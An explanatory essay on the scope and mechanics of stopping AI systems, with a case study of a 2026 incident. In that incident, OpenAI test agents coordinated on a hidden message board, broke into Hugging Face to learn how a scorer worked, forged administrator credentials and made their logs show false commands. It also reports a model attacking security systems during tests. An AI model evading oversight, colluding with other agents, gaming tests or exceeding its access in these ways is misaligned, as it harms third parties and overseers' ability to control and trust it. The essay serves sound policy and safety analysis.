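# Who may stop an AI system, and how far a stop order reaches: single agents, fleets, organisations and states

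## What is being stopped, and who can order it?

A stop order for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an instruction to halt it, pause it, slow it down or take it out of use. A shop manager who ends one chatbot conversation gives such an order, and so does a government that closes a model to everyone in its territory. One model may be answering a very large number of people at once, the software that acts on its answers often belongs to another company, and both may run on computers that a third company owns. Legislators and newspapers usually talk about a "kill switch", but that phrase fits today's AI systems badly because it suggests one machine with one button. An order to "stop the AI" is therefore unclear until somebody specifies its *scope*, meaning which running copies, users, uses or places it should cover.

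### From one conversation to a whole country

In an invented but ordinary case, an online furniture retailer wants software to deal with complaints. It pays a developer for access to a model, which the developer runs in a data centre rented from a cloud company. The retailer's own programmers write the code that connects the model to the shop's orders, email and refunds, and run that code on a server elsewhere.

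Training a model produces a large set of numbers, called its *weights*, which are stored in a file. The model runs only when a computer loads the weights and computes with them, a process called *inference*. The file can be copied exactly, so deleting it from one machine leaves copies on other machines intact.

When a customer opens a chat about a broken lamp, the developer's servers start an *instance* of the model, which is one running copy with its own task and context (the text it works from). *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties an instance to one context window and one initial user, which makes it roughly a single chat session, though even regenerating a reply creates a new instance. "Copy" is a loose word here, because many conversations can share the same loaded weights. Each conversation can end without disturbing the rest.

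An instance that only produces text cannot refund anybody. It becomes an *agent* when software lets it use tools. That software, the *agent program*, is conventional code that sends the conversation to the model, reads the reply and carries out the requests in it. The program also holds the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that open the refund system. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, rightly stresses this division between model and program. He writes that a model asked to send an email "emits a request and nothing more". If the retailer revokes the program's key to the refund system, the program cannot pay out anything through it, whatever text the model generates.

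On a busy Saturday the retailer might have four hundred of these conversations open. All the agents that one operator runs on the same model or software make up its *fleet*. Because they share a program, a fault in one is quite likely to be present in all of them. The developer also sells access to the same model to a bank, a school and a rival furniture shop, and the retailer's fleet is one account within that larger *service*. All use within a country is wider still, and includes the developer's customers there, its competitors' customers, and anyone who has downloaded published weights and runs them at home.

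Some of these scopes already exist as commercial settings. MuleSoft, which the software firm Salesforce owns, has built an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or an entire company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Singapore AISI (2026), the country's AI safety institute, gives similar switches as example practice for agents. They work at the level of the task, the session and the system, and the agent cannot tamper with them. MuleSoft's switch covers at most one customer's account, so it would serve the retailer well but could not reach the bank that relies on the same model.

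### Slowing, pausing, ending, withdrawing, deleting

Scope settles how much the order covers. The order also needs a verb, and the candidates do quite different things to the furniture shop.

*Throttling* slows a system without halting it. The developer could cut the number of requests it accepts from the retailer each minute, or the retailer could cap refunds at ten an hour. A similar measure is to disable one capability, so that the agent still answers questions about delivery dates but can no longer pay out money. *Suspending* halts the system with the intention of resuming, which normally means keeping the state of each open conversation. *Shutting down* ends the running processes, and whoever restarts them may have to begin from nothing. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, treats throttling, restricting a capability, suspending and shutting down as separate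 measures on a graduated scale.

*Withdrawing* a system from a market is more a legal and commercial act than a technical one. The supplier stops offering the product, but copies that customers already run on their own machines may keep running. European Union law addresses this by distinguishing withdrawal from recall, which Perez notes extends to "taking out of service or disabling the use" of systems that customers already have.

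*Deleting the weights* is the only one of these measures that nobody can reverse, if it removes every copy. American regulators have imposed it, and Perez counts model-deletion orders among the stopping powers that courts and agencies already have. But deletion is a poor emergency measure, because investigators may need the weights to find out what went wrong. The bill in Congress would require a company to preserve them after a stop order for a covered incident.

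None of these actions undoes what an agent has already done. If it has emailed a customer, paid a refund and changed a record in the order database, shutting it down reverses none of those steps. Requests it has sent that are still pending may also go through. A stop limits further harm, but someone still has to repair the earlier harm.

### The right to order and the means to carry out

*Stop authority* is the right, under a law, a contract or a company's internal rules, to order a stop of a given scope. *Stop capability* is the technical means of carrying out a stop. The kill-switch picture doesn't distinguish between the two. The person or body that gives the order is its *issuer*, and the party that operates the controls is its *executor*. A passer-by who stops an escalator is both, but in the furniture shop's case the issuer and executor are often different parties.

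Suppose that the retailer's head of customer service learns that the agents are refunding goods nobody has returned. Company policy authorises her to halt the whole fleet, but she can't do it herself because she has no login to the server, and the contractor who has one is on a plane. A consumer regulator would be in much the same position. It might have the power to order the retailer to stop, but it has no access to the retailer's systems, so its order would take effect only when someone at the retailer acted on it.

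Someone may also be able to stop a system without being entitled to. A technician in the data centre that houses the model could stop it answering the furniture shop by cutting the power to several racks of servers, but his employer's contract with the developer would hardly entitle him to do so over a few bad refunds. He would also cut off the bank and the school, while the retailer's agent program, which runs in a different building, would keep going with its last instructions still pending. The developer is somewhere between the technician and the head of customer service. It can close the retailer's account within seconds, but whether it is allowed to depends on the terms the two companies signed.

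A customer who notices the fault may have more trouble getting the system stopped than any of them. Chan and colleagues note that it may be unclear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system, which is partly why they propose identifiers for individual instances.

By Perez's account, a real case in June 2026 had the same structure. The U.S. Commerce Department directed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access by any foreign national to two of its most capable models. The department was the issuer, and only Anthropic could be the executor. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. The part of a stop's effect that falls outside its intended scope is *overreach*, and here it arose entirely because the company's controls could not produce the scope the government had named. Access returned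 in stages, ending on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the specific safeguard bypass the government had cited. Such requirements, which specify what someone must show and to whom before a stopped system may run again, are *restart conditions*.

### Perez's four questions

Perez's article tries to turn all this into something lawyers can check an institution against. He poses four questions. The first, on technical affordances, is what can be interrupted, at which point, by whom, how quickly and with what collateral harm. The second, on interruption authority, is who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection. The third, on epistemic triggers, is what evidence or signal is enough to justify a stop. The fourth, on epistemic standing, is whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop. The executor of a stop falls under the first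 question and the issuer under the second.

For the escalator, all four answers are simple. A red button halts the steps, anyone present may press it, the danger is visible, and common sense is enough qualification. The refunds are harder. The retailer can disconnect the refund tool in a minute, but it cannot recover the money already refunded. It has authority over its own agents but not over the developer's model, and the reverse is true of the developer. One odd refund is very weak evidence. Forty in an hour probably justify a halt, but someone has to set that threshold beforehand and assign a person to count.

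People most easily overlook the question of whose knowledge counts. The finance clerk sees the losses, while the developer may see little more than text going in and out. Customers also know about the refunds but have little incentive to complain. Perez finds that in almost every AI law and framework he examined, the knowledge a stop would be based on comes from the regulated firm itself. Outsiders can know a lot and still lack the decisive fact. In July 2026 the model-hosting company Hugging Face detected and halted an intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four more days to trace it to agents that OpenAI had been testing.

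Perez's claim that stopping is not fundamentally an engineering problem seems too strong, partly because of his own study of 1,213 incidents. Among incidents where a stop was possible but absent, he found that those involving informational, economic and societal harms mostly lacked someone with the legal authority to act, while those involving physical harms or agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity. This objection does not undermine the four questions, since one of them covers technical capacity. However, they leave out restart, whose neglect Perez criticises elsewhere in the article.

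### Layers, and who owns them

The technical ability to stop an AI system is also spread among different parties. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the possible controls into *intervention levels*, from the chips and buildings that an AI system needs to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more *intervention owners*, the parties with technical control over the switch at that level. An intervention owner need not be the AI system's developer or the company that owns the system.

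Perez offers a compatible map with six places at which a halt can happen, and the furniture shop has all six:

- The developer can stop the model generating output, but the program may still carry out instructions it has already received.
- The retailer can cut the connection to a tool, in which case the program may retry or find another route (store credit instead of a refund, say).
- The retailer or its cloud operator can shut down the program's server, and someone can start the program again on another one.
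- The developer can shut down the servers that run the model, which leaves the agent program alive.
- Below these lie the processors, where control would fall to a chip maker or a regulator.
- The electricity supply is in the hands of the data centre or a utility, and cutting it may corrupt the logs that investigators need.

Both maps are approximate, as their makers admit. Perez notes that the July incident revealed another place to intervene, a shared store of software components that OpenAI's agents had been using to pass messages.

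CSET observes that each level has both narrow and broad interventions. An engineer working on the network can block a single internet address or cut the connections between many addresses. One working on the infrastructure can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. A hardware control is therefore not always broader than a software control. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage.

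Even options that look narrow can stop more than intended. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cautions that an internet address may not reliably identify an agent instance. All four hundred of the retailer's agents might reach the refund system from one server with one address, so the smallest available network block would stop the entire fleet. At the broad end, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes data-centre controls that include kill switches in chips and limits on the links between chips. A kill switch in a chip stops whatever is running on it, whether or not it belongs to the retailer.

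The CSET paper suggests that anyone about to issue an order work out where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. Perez's four questions leave out verification, while the CSET list leaves out whether the issuer has any right to give the order. An issuer needs both lists, because the answers change with nearly every step up in scope.

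| Unit stopped | Usual issuer | Usual executor | Typical overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task or conversation (an instance) | The user, or a supervisor at the retailer | The retailer, through the agent program | Legitimate work in the same conversation |
| One agent with its tools | The retailer | The retailer, by revoking a credential | Other agents that share the credential |
| A fleet | The retailer's management | The retailer or its cloud operator; the developer, by closing the account | Every agent that was working properly |
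| A company's service | The developer, or a government that directs it | The developer | All other customers of the same model |
| A data centre or its chips | The data-centre operator; in some proposals, a regulator | The data-centre operator | Unrelated tenants, and logs that investigators need |
| All use within a country | A government | Developers, cloud companies and network operators, each for its own part | Lawful uses, and users abroad where the executor cannot sort people by place |
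| The weights themselves | A court, a regulator or the developer | Whoever holds each copy | Evidence, and any chance of a restart |

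## How can one running agent be stopped without stopping others?

The furniture shop's refund agent runs in more than one place, so anyone who wants to stop it and leave the other 399 agents running has to choose where to interrupt it. That choice determines what continues afterwards and who else loses service.

Most agents work in a loop. The program carries out a request from the model, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back for the next reply. A long job may take hundreds of turns.

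### Where to break the loop

The lightest intervention cancels the reply that the model is generating. Nobody else notices, since the developer's servers drop only one request among many. But this breaks the agent's loop only from the next turn onwards. If the previous reply asked for a payment to a supplier, the program may already have passed that request to the bank, which doesn't need the model to complete it. Many programs also retry when a reply fails to arrive, and some can switch to a different model. MuleSoft advertises that its customers can repoint a stored reference from OpenAI to Anthropic, and "every agent using it flips instantly". A halt at one developer's model then lasts only until somebody switches to another developer's. The developer can make the halt firmer by refusing every request from the retailer's account, but that stops all four hundred agents.

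Ending the agent program stops its requests to the model until somebody restarts the program. Other callers, such as a bank or a school, can still use the model. Each request usually contains the whole conversation, so once the requests stop, the developer's servers have nothing left to do for that agent. However, ending the program may not stop work it has already handed to other software, such as a payment in a bank's queue or a task given to a *sub-agent*, which is an agent that another agent has started to do part of its work. A sub-agent often has its own process and can keep running after its parent stops.

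If one program runs many agents, ending that program to stop one agent stops them all. MuleSoft, which sells a product to address this problem, claims that most platforms offer no finer control, so operators have to shut down the shared environment and every healthy agent in it. Microsoft's documentation page *Stop a session* describes a command that ends one named session of one named agent on the company's hosting service. The command returns only a confirmation, without listing what the session had started.

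Finding those leftovers can be tedious. To deal with a stuck agent, administrators following guidance on the site of ServiceNow, which makes workflow software, terminate running background jobs by name, then open a separate table, filter it for plans still in progress and cancel those too. The agent may also start again, because its *trigger*, a rule that starts an agent when a record meets some condition, can match the same record repeatedly. According to ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026), a badly configured trigger can process one incident five or more times a day, across dozens of records, for several days, and the customer pays each time. The company's "kill switch" therefore acts on the trigger, since stopping an agent while its trigger stays on would achieve very little.

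The retailer can also leave the agent running but restrict what it can access. It might withdraw the refund tool from this one agent, or block the agent's connections to everything except a logging server. The agent then keeps making requests that fail, which costs money but preserves the conversation for investigators. Other agents can keep working as long as the block applies only to this agent's identity. Disabling the tool itself would stop every agent, and perhaps every employee, from using it, and blocking a shared network address would similarly affect everything that uses that address. Requests that got through before the block will still be processed.

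Shutting down hardware is nearly always the wrong way to stop a single agent. Disconnecting a shared chip interrupts other users' work, and the service will normally send the agent's next request to another machine. Cutting power to the server that runs the agent's program would stop the agent, but it would also stop everything else on that server and lose whatever the program had not yet written to disk. The exception is an agent that has a machine to itself, such as one that uses downloaded weights on a desktop computer. Unplugging that computer stops both the model and the program without affecting anyone else, though a payment already scheduled at a bank would still go out.

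All of this assumes that the operator knows where the agent is. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that restricting an account or filtering an address could deal with a person who misuses a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has left its test environment without the operator's knowledge might require several broader interventions at once.

### One key for everyone, or one each

Revoking an agent's credentials leaves the model and the program running but shuts them out of the systems they act on. This is probably the most useful way to stop a single agent, provided the agent has its own credentials.

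Suppose the retailer gave all four hundred agents the same key to the refund system. If agent 212 starts refunding goods that nobody returned, the system's records don't show which agent is responsible, because every request uses the same key. Even if someone works it out, the retailer must either cancel the key, which stops all the agents from issuing refunds, or leave it valid and keep losing money. If each agent has its own key, the retailer can cancel agent 212's and the others can keep issuing refunds.

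Agents usually identify themselves with *tokens*, temporary digital passes that an identity service issues after checking which program is requesting one. *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, MuleSoft's manual for its kill switch, describes a system in which agents reach the model through a relay called the *model proxy*. The proxy reads an identifier from each agent's token and refuses access if it exactly matches one on a list of blocked identifiers. MuleSoft tells customers to register every agent under a unique name and ID. If two agents shared an identifier, blocking it would stop both, and a typing error in the list would leave the intended agent running.

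A relay of this kind also lets an operator stop one agent when many share a paid account at the developer. In MuleSoft's design, the key to the model provider stays in a vault and the agents never handle it, so the operator can refuse agent 212 at the relay while the key remains valid for the others. The developer may still have only one customer account to act on, in which case it cannot stop one agent without stopping all the agents that use the account.

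Separate credentials do not always let administrators stop one agent immediately or without affecting others. Okta, which sells identity services, explains that administrators must manually disable three things (the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server) to stop an agent from obtaining *new* tokens. Tokens already issued may work until they expire, unless the service that receives them checks for revocation. If other applications rely on the same authorization server, disabling it will stop them too. NHIMG, an industry site on machine identity, warns that cut-off procedures tend to fail when an agent works across several online services that each manage their own tokens, because no single control covers them all.

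Sub-agents also make it harder to stop one agent alone. If a parent agent lends its token to a sub-agent, cancelling that token stops both. If the sub-agent has its own token, it can be stopped separately, but only if someone knows it exists. MuleSoft claims that its gateway carries a verified identity through every hand-off between agents, which would help. The company also cites a survey of 306 heads of information security, fewer than half of whom could identify every AI agent running in their organisation. MuleSoft has a commercial interest in that figure, but if it is roughly right, many firms could not issue one credential per agent because they have no complete list of their agents.

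### Four nested stops in one product

Each of the four scopes that Axios listed for MuleSoft's switch contains the one before it. MuleSoft suggests halting a request when a single call goes wrong, a session when a conversation does, an agent when its faults are systemic, and the whole company account only in a real emergency. In the furniture shop, these would mean refusing one refund request, ending the chat about the broken lamp, blocking agent 212, and switching off everything the retailer runs through its MuleSoft account, including agents unrelated to refunds. The operator also chooses between a *soft stop*, which lets work in progress finish, and a *hard stop*, which cuts traffic immediately.

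This design seems right because it lets the operator start small, but the claims about how well it works come from the vendor. MuleSoft says "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it," and Axios repeats the claim without reporting any test of it. MuleSoft also says that quarantining an agent blocks it at every model proxy at once and that no neighbouring agent will accept its requests. But according to the manual, quarantine takes effect only at the proxies where the customer has installed the kill-switch policy, one proxy at a time, and only on gateways that the customer manages itself. A proxy without the policy would remain open, as would any connection to a model that bypasses the gateway. The manual explains how to quarantine a whole agent but not how to stop a single request or session.

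MuleSoft also promises that a "Restore" command returns the agent to the exact state it was in before the freeze, with no manual repair of data, so that a false alarm delays work by only seconds. The command may restore the agent, but it can't reverse what happened elsewhere during the freeze. A supplier's offer may have lapsed, for example, or a colleague may have changed the same record by hand.

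The detector flags an agent, but a person reviews the evidence and decides whether to quarantine the agent. The block takes effect only after that decision, so the speed of the stop depends on whether anyone is watching for alerts. By default, the detector waits an hour before repeating an identical alert about the same agent.

### Stopping a purchasing agent safely

The retailer in this invented case also has an agent that buys stock. The agent misreads a sales report and sets out to buy 4,000 lamps when the shop needs 400. When the head buyer notices at two o'clock, the agent has two sub-agents running. One is emailing suppliers, and a supplier has already accepted an order. The other is changing the supplier code on 900 records in the stock database and has finished 500. The agent has also scheduled a payment of €18,000, which the bank will send at five.

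Halting the parent alone would leave all three activities running. A better order, assuming that the agent program recognises the buyer as someone entitled to stop it, is this:

1. Prevent new work. The buyer disables the trigger that starts the agent and pauses the parent so that it can't make further requests or launch more sub-agents. She does not shut it down yet, because its records show what it has started.
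2. Stop the emailing sub-agent at once. It has nothing half-finished to protect, and each further email could commit the shop to another order.
3. Cancel the payment at the bank from an employee's own login. Revoking the agent's bank key first would not cancel a payment that the bank has already accepted, and it could remove the only login able to cancel it.
4. Settle the database change, then stop the second sub-agent.
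5. Revoke the credentials of all three agents, including any tokens still valid.
6. Shut down their processes, after saving the logs and conversations.
7. Check that the payment has gone from the bank's queue, that no new emails are leaving and that nothing has restarted.

The fourth step needs a technician. If the sub-agent made its changes inside one *transaction*, a group of changes that a database applies completely or not at all, the technician can cancel it and all 900 records keep their old codes. She shouldn't leave the transaction open for long, since it may lock those records and hold up the shop's other software. If the sub-agent saved each record separately, 500 have the new code and 400 the old one, and she has to use the log to reverse or complete the change. Letting the sub-agent finish (a soft stop) makes sense only if the change was correct, but here it came from the same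 misread report.

The sequence suits an agent that is mistaken. If the agent is sending out money every few seconds or finding ways round each block, the buyer should revoke every credential first and accept a mess in the database. Process plant operators also have to shut equipment down in a particular order, and they work out such sequences beforehand.

At the end, nothing further will happen without a person's decision, and the records agree with one another. That is a reasonable meaning for "safe state" in this case. But the supplier still has an accepted order. The shop can ask to cancel it, and whether it succeeds depends on the contract and the supplier's goodwill. Nobody can unsend the emails. If the buyer had noticed at six o'clock, the €18,000 would have been gone too, and the shop would have had to ask the bank or the supplier to return it.

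### The "stop" procedure in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires this kind of stop for *high-risk* systems, which include those for listed uses such as recruitment and certain safety components of products. Under paragraph 4(e) of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company supplying the system) must supply it in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee it intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows it to "come to a halt in a safe state". Paragraph 4(d) separately covers disregarding, overriding or reversing an output. Both duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the Act does not require the same stop mechanism in every system.

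The article does not define a safe state, and no single definition would fit every system. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), uses a smart insulin pump as a running example in its non-binding guide to the article. Switching off the pump could be dangerous for a patient who depends on it. A technical standard may eventually help. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, was open to public comment until 7 October 2026, and its published contents list includes a clause headed "Safe state transition".

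The wording also does not mention single instances. It refers to interrupting "the system", so a provider could apparently comply with a button that halts all four hundred agents together. Proportionality might count against that design where a narrower one is easy to build.

Perez objects that Article 14 leaves open who may stop the system and when. That is fair if the article is read alone, but the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives part of the answer. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and can largely decide how to organise them. The law therefore requires somebody inside the company to have authority but doesn't specify their rank or how many people must have it. Neither article gives a customer or bystander a right to stop the system. A deployer must suspend use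 without undue delay if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. This duty falls on the organisation and concerns the whole system, and it gives an employee watching one agent no threshold for halting that agent.

None of this binds anyone yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone the high-risk duties, including Article 14, from 2 August 2026, because standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I. Machinery now follows its own regulation, which is to gain equivalent requirements by 2 August 2028.

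A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Article 14 would probably never apply to the lamp-buying agent, since ordinary purchasing is not among the listed uses.

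## How can an order reach every copy in a fleet?

The furniture shop has to find only one agent to stop agent 212, but to stop its whole fleet it has to find all four hundred, plus the three that a programmer started for a test last month and forgot about. The shop needs a complete list of its agents, a separate identity for each, a channel that reaches all of them and proof that each has halted. It also needs a rule for agents that have lost contact and can't receive a stop order.

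### Counting the agents

Agents start and finish all day, so a list of them is out of date within minutes. The operator should therefore block new launches before sending the stop order, then compare the replies with the list. Suppose 391 of the 400 agents confirm that they have stopped, five turn out to have finished earlier, and four don't reply. Without the list, the shop wouldn't know that it still had four agents to track down. The three forgotten test agents are a bigger worry because nobody expects a reply from them.

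Even a developer can lose track of its own models. In July 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI set out to shut down every job that used a family of internal research models. According to its technical report, published in August, staff had reported all the jobs shut down by 23 July. On 29 July they shut down a little-used version from the same family that they had only just identified. A retailer whose agents run on several vendors' platforms would probably find it even harder to track every copy.

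A reply of "stopped" is also weak proof when it comes from the software that has gone wrong. The shop would do better to check records that the agent can't alter, such as whether the refund system has received the agent's key since the order. Some evidence for this precaution comes from the July incident, which the non-profit research group METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that worked out how to make their logs show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such substitutions, all of them small.

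### A stop command or a permission that runs out

The obvious way to halt a fleet is to send every agent a stop command. Agents that receive it can halt within seconds, but an agent behind a broken network link never receives it and may keep running indefinitely.

The alternative is to give each agent a temporary permission to work, which engineers call a *lease*. It expires after a few minutes unless the agent renews it. To stop the fleet, the operator refuses all renewals. An agent that has lost contact can't renew either, so it stops without receiving any order.

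Suppose a permission lasts *L* minutes and agents renew it every *R* minutes, with *R* shorter than *L*. An agent that loses contact *t* minutes after its last renewal can run for another *L* − *t* minutes. Since *t* lies between 0 and *R*, the agent halts between *L* − *R* and *L* minutes after losing contact. With a 10-minute permission renewed every 5 minutes, the delay is 5 to 10 minutes, or 7.5 on average if contact fails at a random moment. An agent that lost contact an hour before the stop order has therefore already halted.

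| Mechanism | Delay for an agent in contact | Delay for an agent out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command alone | Seconds | No limit |
| 10-minute permission, renewed every 5 minutes | Up to 5 minutes, if the agent halts when the operator refuses renewal | 5 to 10 minutes after it loses contact |
| Both | Seconds | 5 to 10 minutes after it loses contact |

The shop should use both, but lapsing permissions have a drawback. If the renewal service fails, healthy agents begin to stop after five minutes, and after ten the whole fleet is down. With a one-minute permission renewed every 30 seconds, customer service would begin to shut down after only half a minute of network trouble. A sensible compromise is to put the short permission on the refund tool alone. An agent that loses contact with the renewal service can then still answer questions about delivery dates, but not issue refunds.

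The refund system, rather than the agent, should check whether the permission is still valid, because a faulty agent program might ignore its own clock. The agents must also be unable to issue permissions to themselves, because an expiry time does not stop an agent that can replace its expired permission. In the July incident, OpenAI found that its agents had obtained a signing key and used it to make new administrator credentials.

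### What one failure says about the other copies

Copies of a model have the same weights and, within one fleet, usually the same instructions and tools, so a situation that causes one agent to fail may well cause the others to fail too. By contrast, a manager who catches a human clerk refunding goods that nobody returned learns little about the other clerks. The agents' conversations differ, however, so Agent 212 may have gone wrong because of a flaw that all four hundred share, or because one customer typed something designed to mislead it.

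The healthy appearance of the other 399 agents is only weak evidence that they don't share the flaw. Suppose every agent has a flaw that shows up in one conversation out of 400. With 400 conversations open, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (399/400)^400, or about 63%, and quite often there will be exactly one. The shop could replay the suspect conversation to fresh copies in a closed test environment. If most of them make the same mistake, the cause is shared. If none does, the cause may still be shared, because models choose their words partly by chance. A mistake that occurs in 5% of replays would not appear in 20 replays more than a third of the time.

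Some evidence suggests that dangerous tendencies depend on which model is running. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that offers a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while the newer Astra never did.

But the weights aren't the whole explanation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to break into other systems can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI made these measurements itself, on models it sells or plans to sell, but they give a reason to be careful about treating every user of a model as one group. If the furniture shop's agents misbehave, that is strong evidence about the shop's other agents and weaker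 evidence about a bank that has built different software around the same model.

### The Hugging Face incident as a problem of scope

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack flawed software. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent model for internal research. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. According to METR, roughly 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

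Halting only the 700 attackers would not have been enough, because about 500 other agents would still have had access to the same message board, where agents had posted stolen credentials and methods of attack. Halting the ringleader would not have been enough either. METR identified one agent that sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that led back to that agent, and shutting it down would not have withdrawn those assignments.

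The agents also picked up goals from one another. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Agents that influence each other this way need to be stopped together, and somebody also has to close the channel they communicate through. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board in early July as a side effect of repairing the software store that hosted it, but agents had built a new one by 8 July.

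Stopping a single model would also have worked poorly. The internal research model drove most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol joined in. Halting Sol everywhere would have cut off OpenAI's customers, whose version had safeguards that the test version lacked. The attackers were all part of the ExploitGym test, so stopping that test was probably the best option. It would still have halted many agents with no known part in the attack, since the 1,200 known to be involved were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands in the test. With hindsight, OpenAI might have stopped only the agents working on a set of 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that set.

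### Who knew, and who could stop it

OpenAI had the means to stop these agents at any point. Its staff saw several early signs of trouble, but not all of the signs reached the same people. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the software store, responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By OpenAI's account, the leaders of that response did not grasp the significance of the message board, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

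Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a company missing warning signs and failing to act on them. The decision on 27 June seems the most instructive of these failures, because the responders had found the right test and considered stopping it, but had no rule requiring them to stop when in doubt.

Hugging Face, by contrast, could defend its own servers while agents were inside its systems between 11 and 13 July, but it had no control over the computers that ran the agents and didn't know whose they were. Its public notice of 16 July mentioned only an outside party, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

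The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents almost by accident. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving the software store. The next day, staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response to the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Its investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's software store. Each company therefore held part of the evidence, and OpenAI made the link four days after the public notice and nine days after the attack began.

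Perez, citing OpenAI's first public statement, credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion. But METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and that the attack wound down afterwards. This makes it harder to say how much Hugging Face did to end it. Hugging Face could halt only the intrusion into its own systems, and other agents went on attacking OpenAI's internal network until 19 July.

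OpenAI then widened the stop in stages. On 20 July its staff disabled 311 sections of the software store that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July the company had shut down the model family. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it.

The evidence for this chronology is uneven. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and read much of the material with the help of AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It did not examine how OpenAI had detected or handled the incident, so the account of who knew what inside the company depends on OpenAI's own statements. In September the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI still had not released the logs Casar and other members of Congress had requested.

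### Identifiers that an outsider could use

Hugging Face's difficulty is common. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the victim of a romance scam sees only the invented persona, and the owner of a server under attack sees only a record of requests. Neither has a direct way to find the operator.

Chan and colleagues propose that an agent present an ID whenever it uses an online service. The ID has a unique identifier and contains or links to a set of attributes. They suggest an identifier that combines a code for the system, shared by every instance, with a code for the particular instance. Several of the possible attributes would help someone who wants an agent stopped.

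| Field | What it would tell an outsider |
|---|---|
| System code | Which model or product to name in a request for a wide stop |
| Instance code | Which single conversation or run to name in a request for a narrow stop |
| Links to ancestors and descendants | Which agents started this one, and which ones it has started |
| Deployer | Which organisation runs the system and can shut it down |
| Incident record | Whether the same system has failed in this way before |
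| Link to a verified legal identity | Which person or company is behind the agent, if the outsider is authorised to know |

In one scenario, a shopping agent malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums. Each forum could block the agent's key, but the agent could move to other sites. If the forums all report the same ID to the deployer, the deployer can see that the complaints concern one agent and shut it down. In another scenario, an agent starts sub-agents to make scam calls, possibly through several deployers. Links from each sub-agent to its ancestors would let investigators trace a call back to the original agent.

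The last field in the table comes from *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which calls it *identity binding*. Someone checks the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and could presumably pass on an urgent request to stop.

The basic scheme has no code for a whole fleet. The system code covers everyone who uses the model, and the instance code covers one conversation, so neither identifies the furniture shop's four hundred agents as a group. The paper also defines the deployer as the organisation that runs the AI system for users, which here would mean the model's developer, and leaves chains of deployers for later work. A supplier flooded with mistaken orders from the shop could therefore end up contacting the developer, whose quickest remedy is to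 close the shop's whole account. Adding a code for the operator and an emergency contact would fix this fairly easily, but Chan and colleagues include neither in the starting set of attributes they tentatively suggest.

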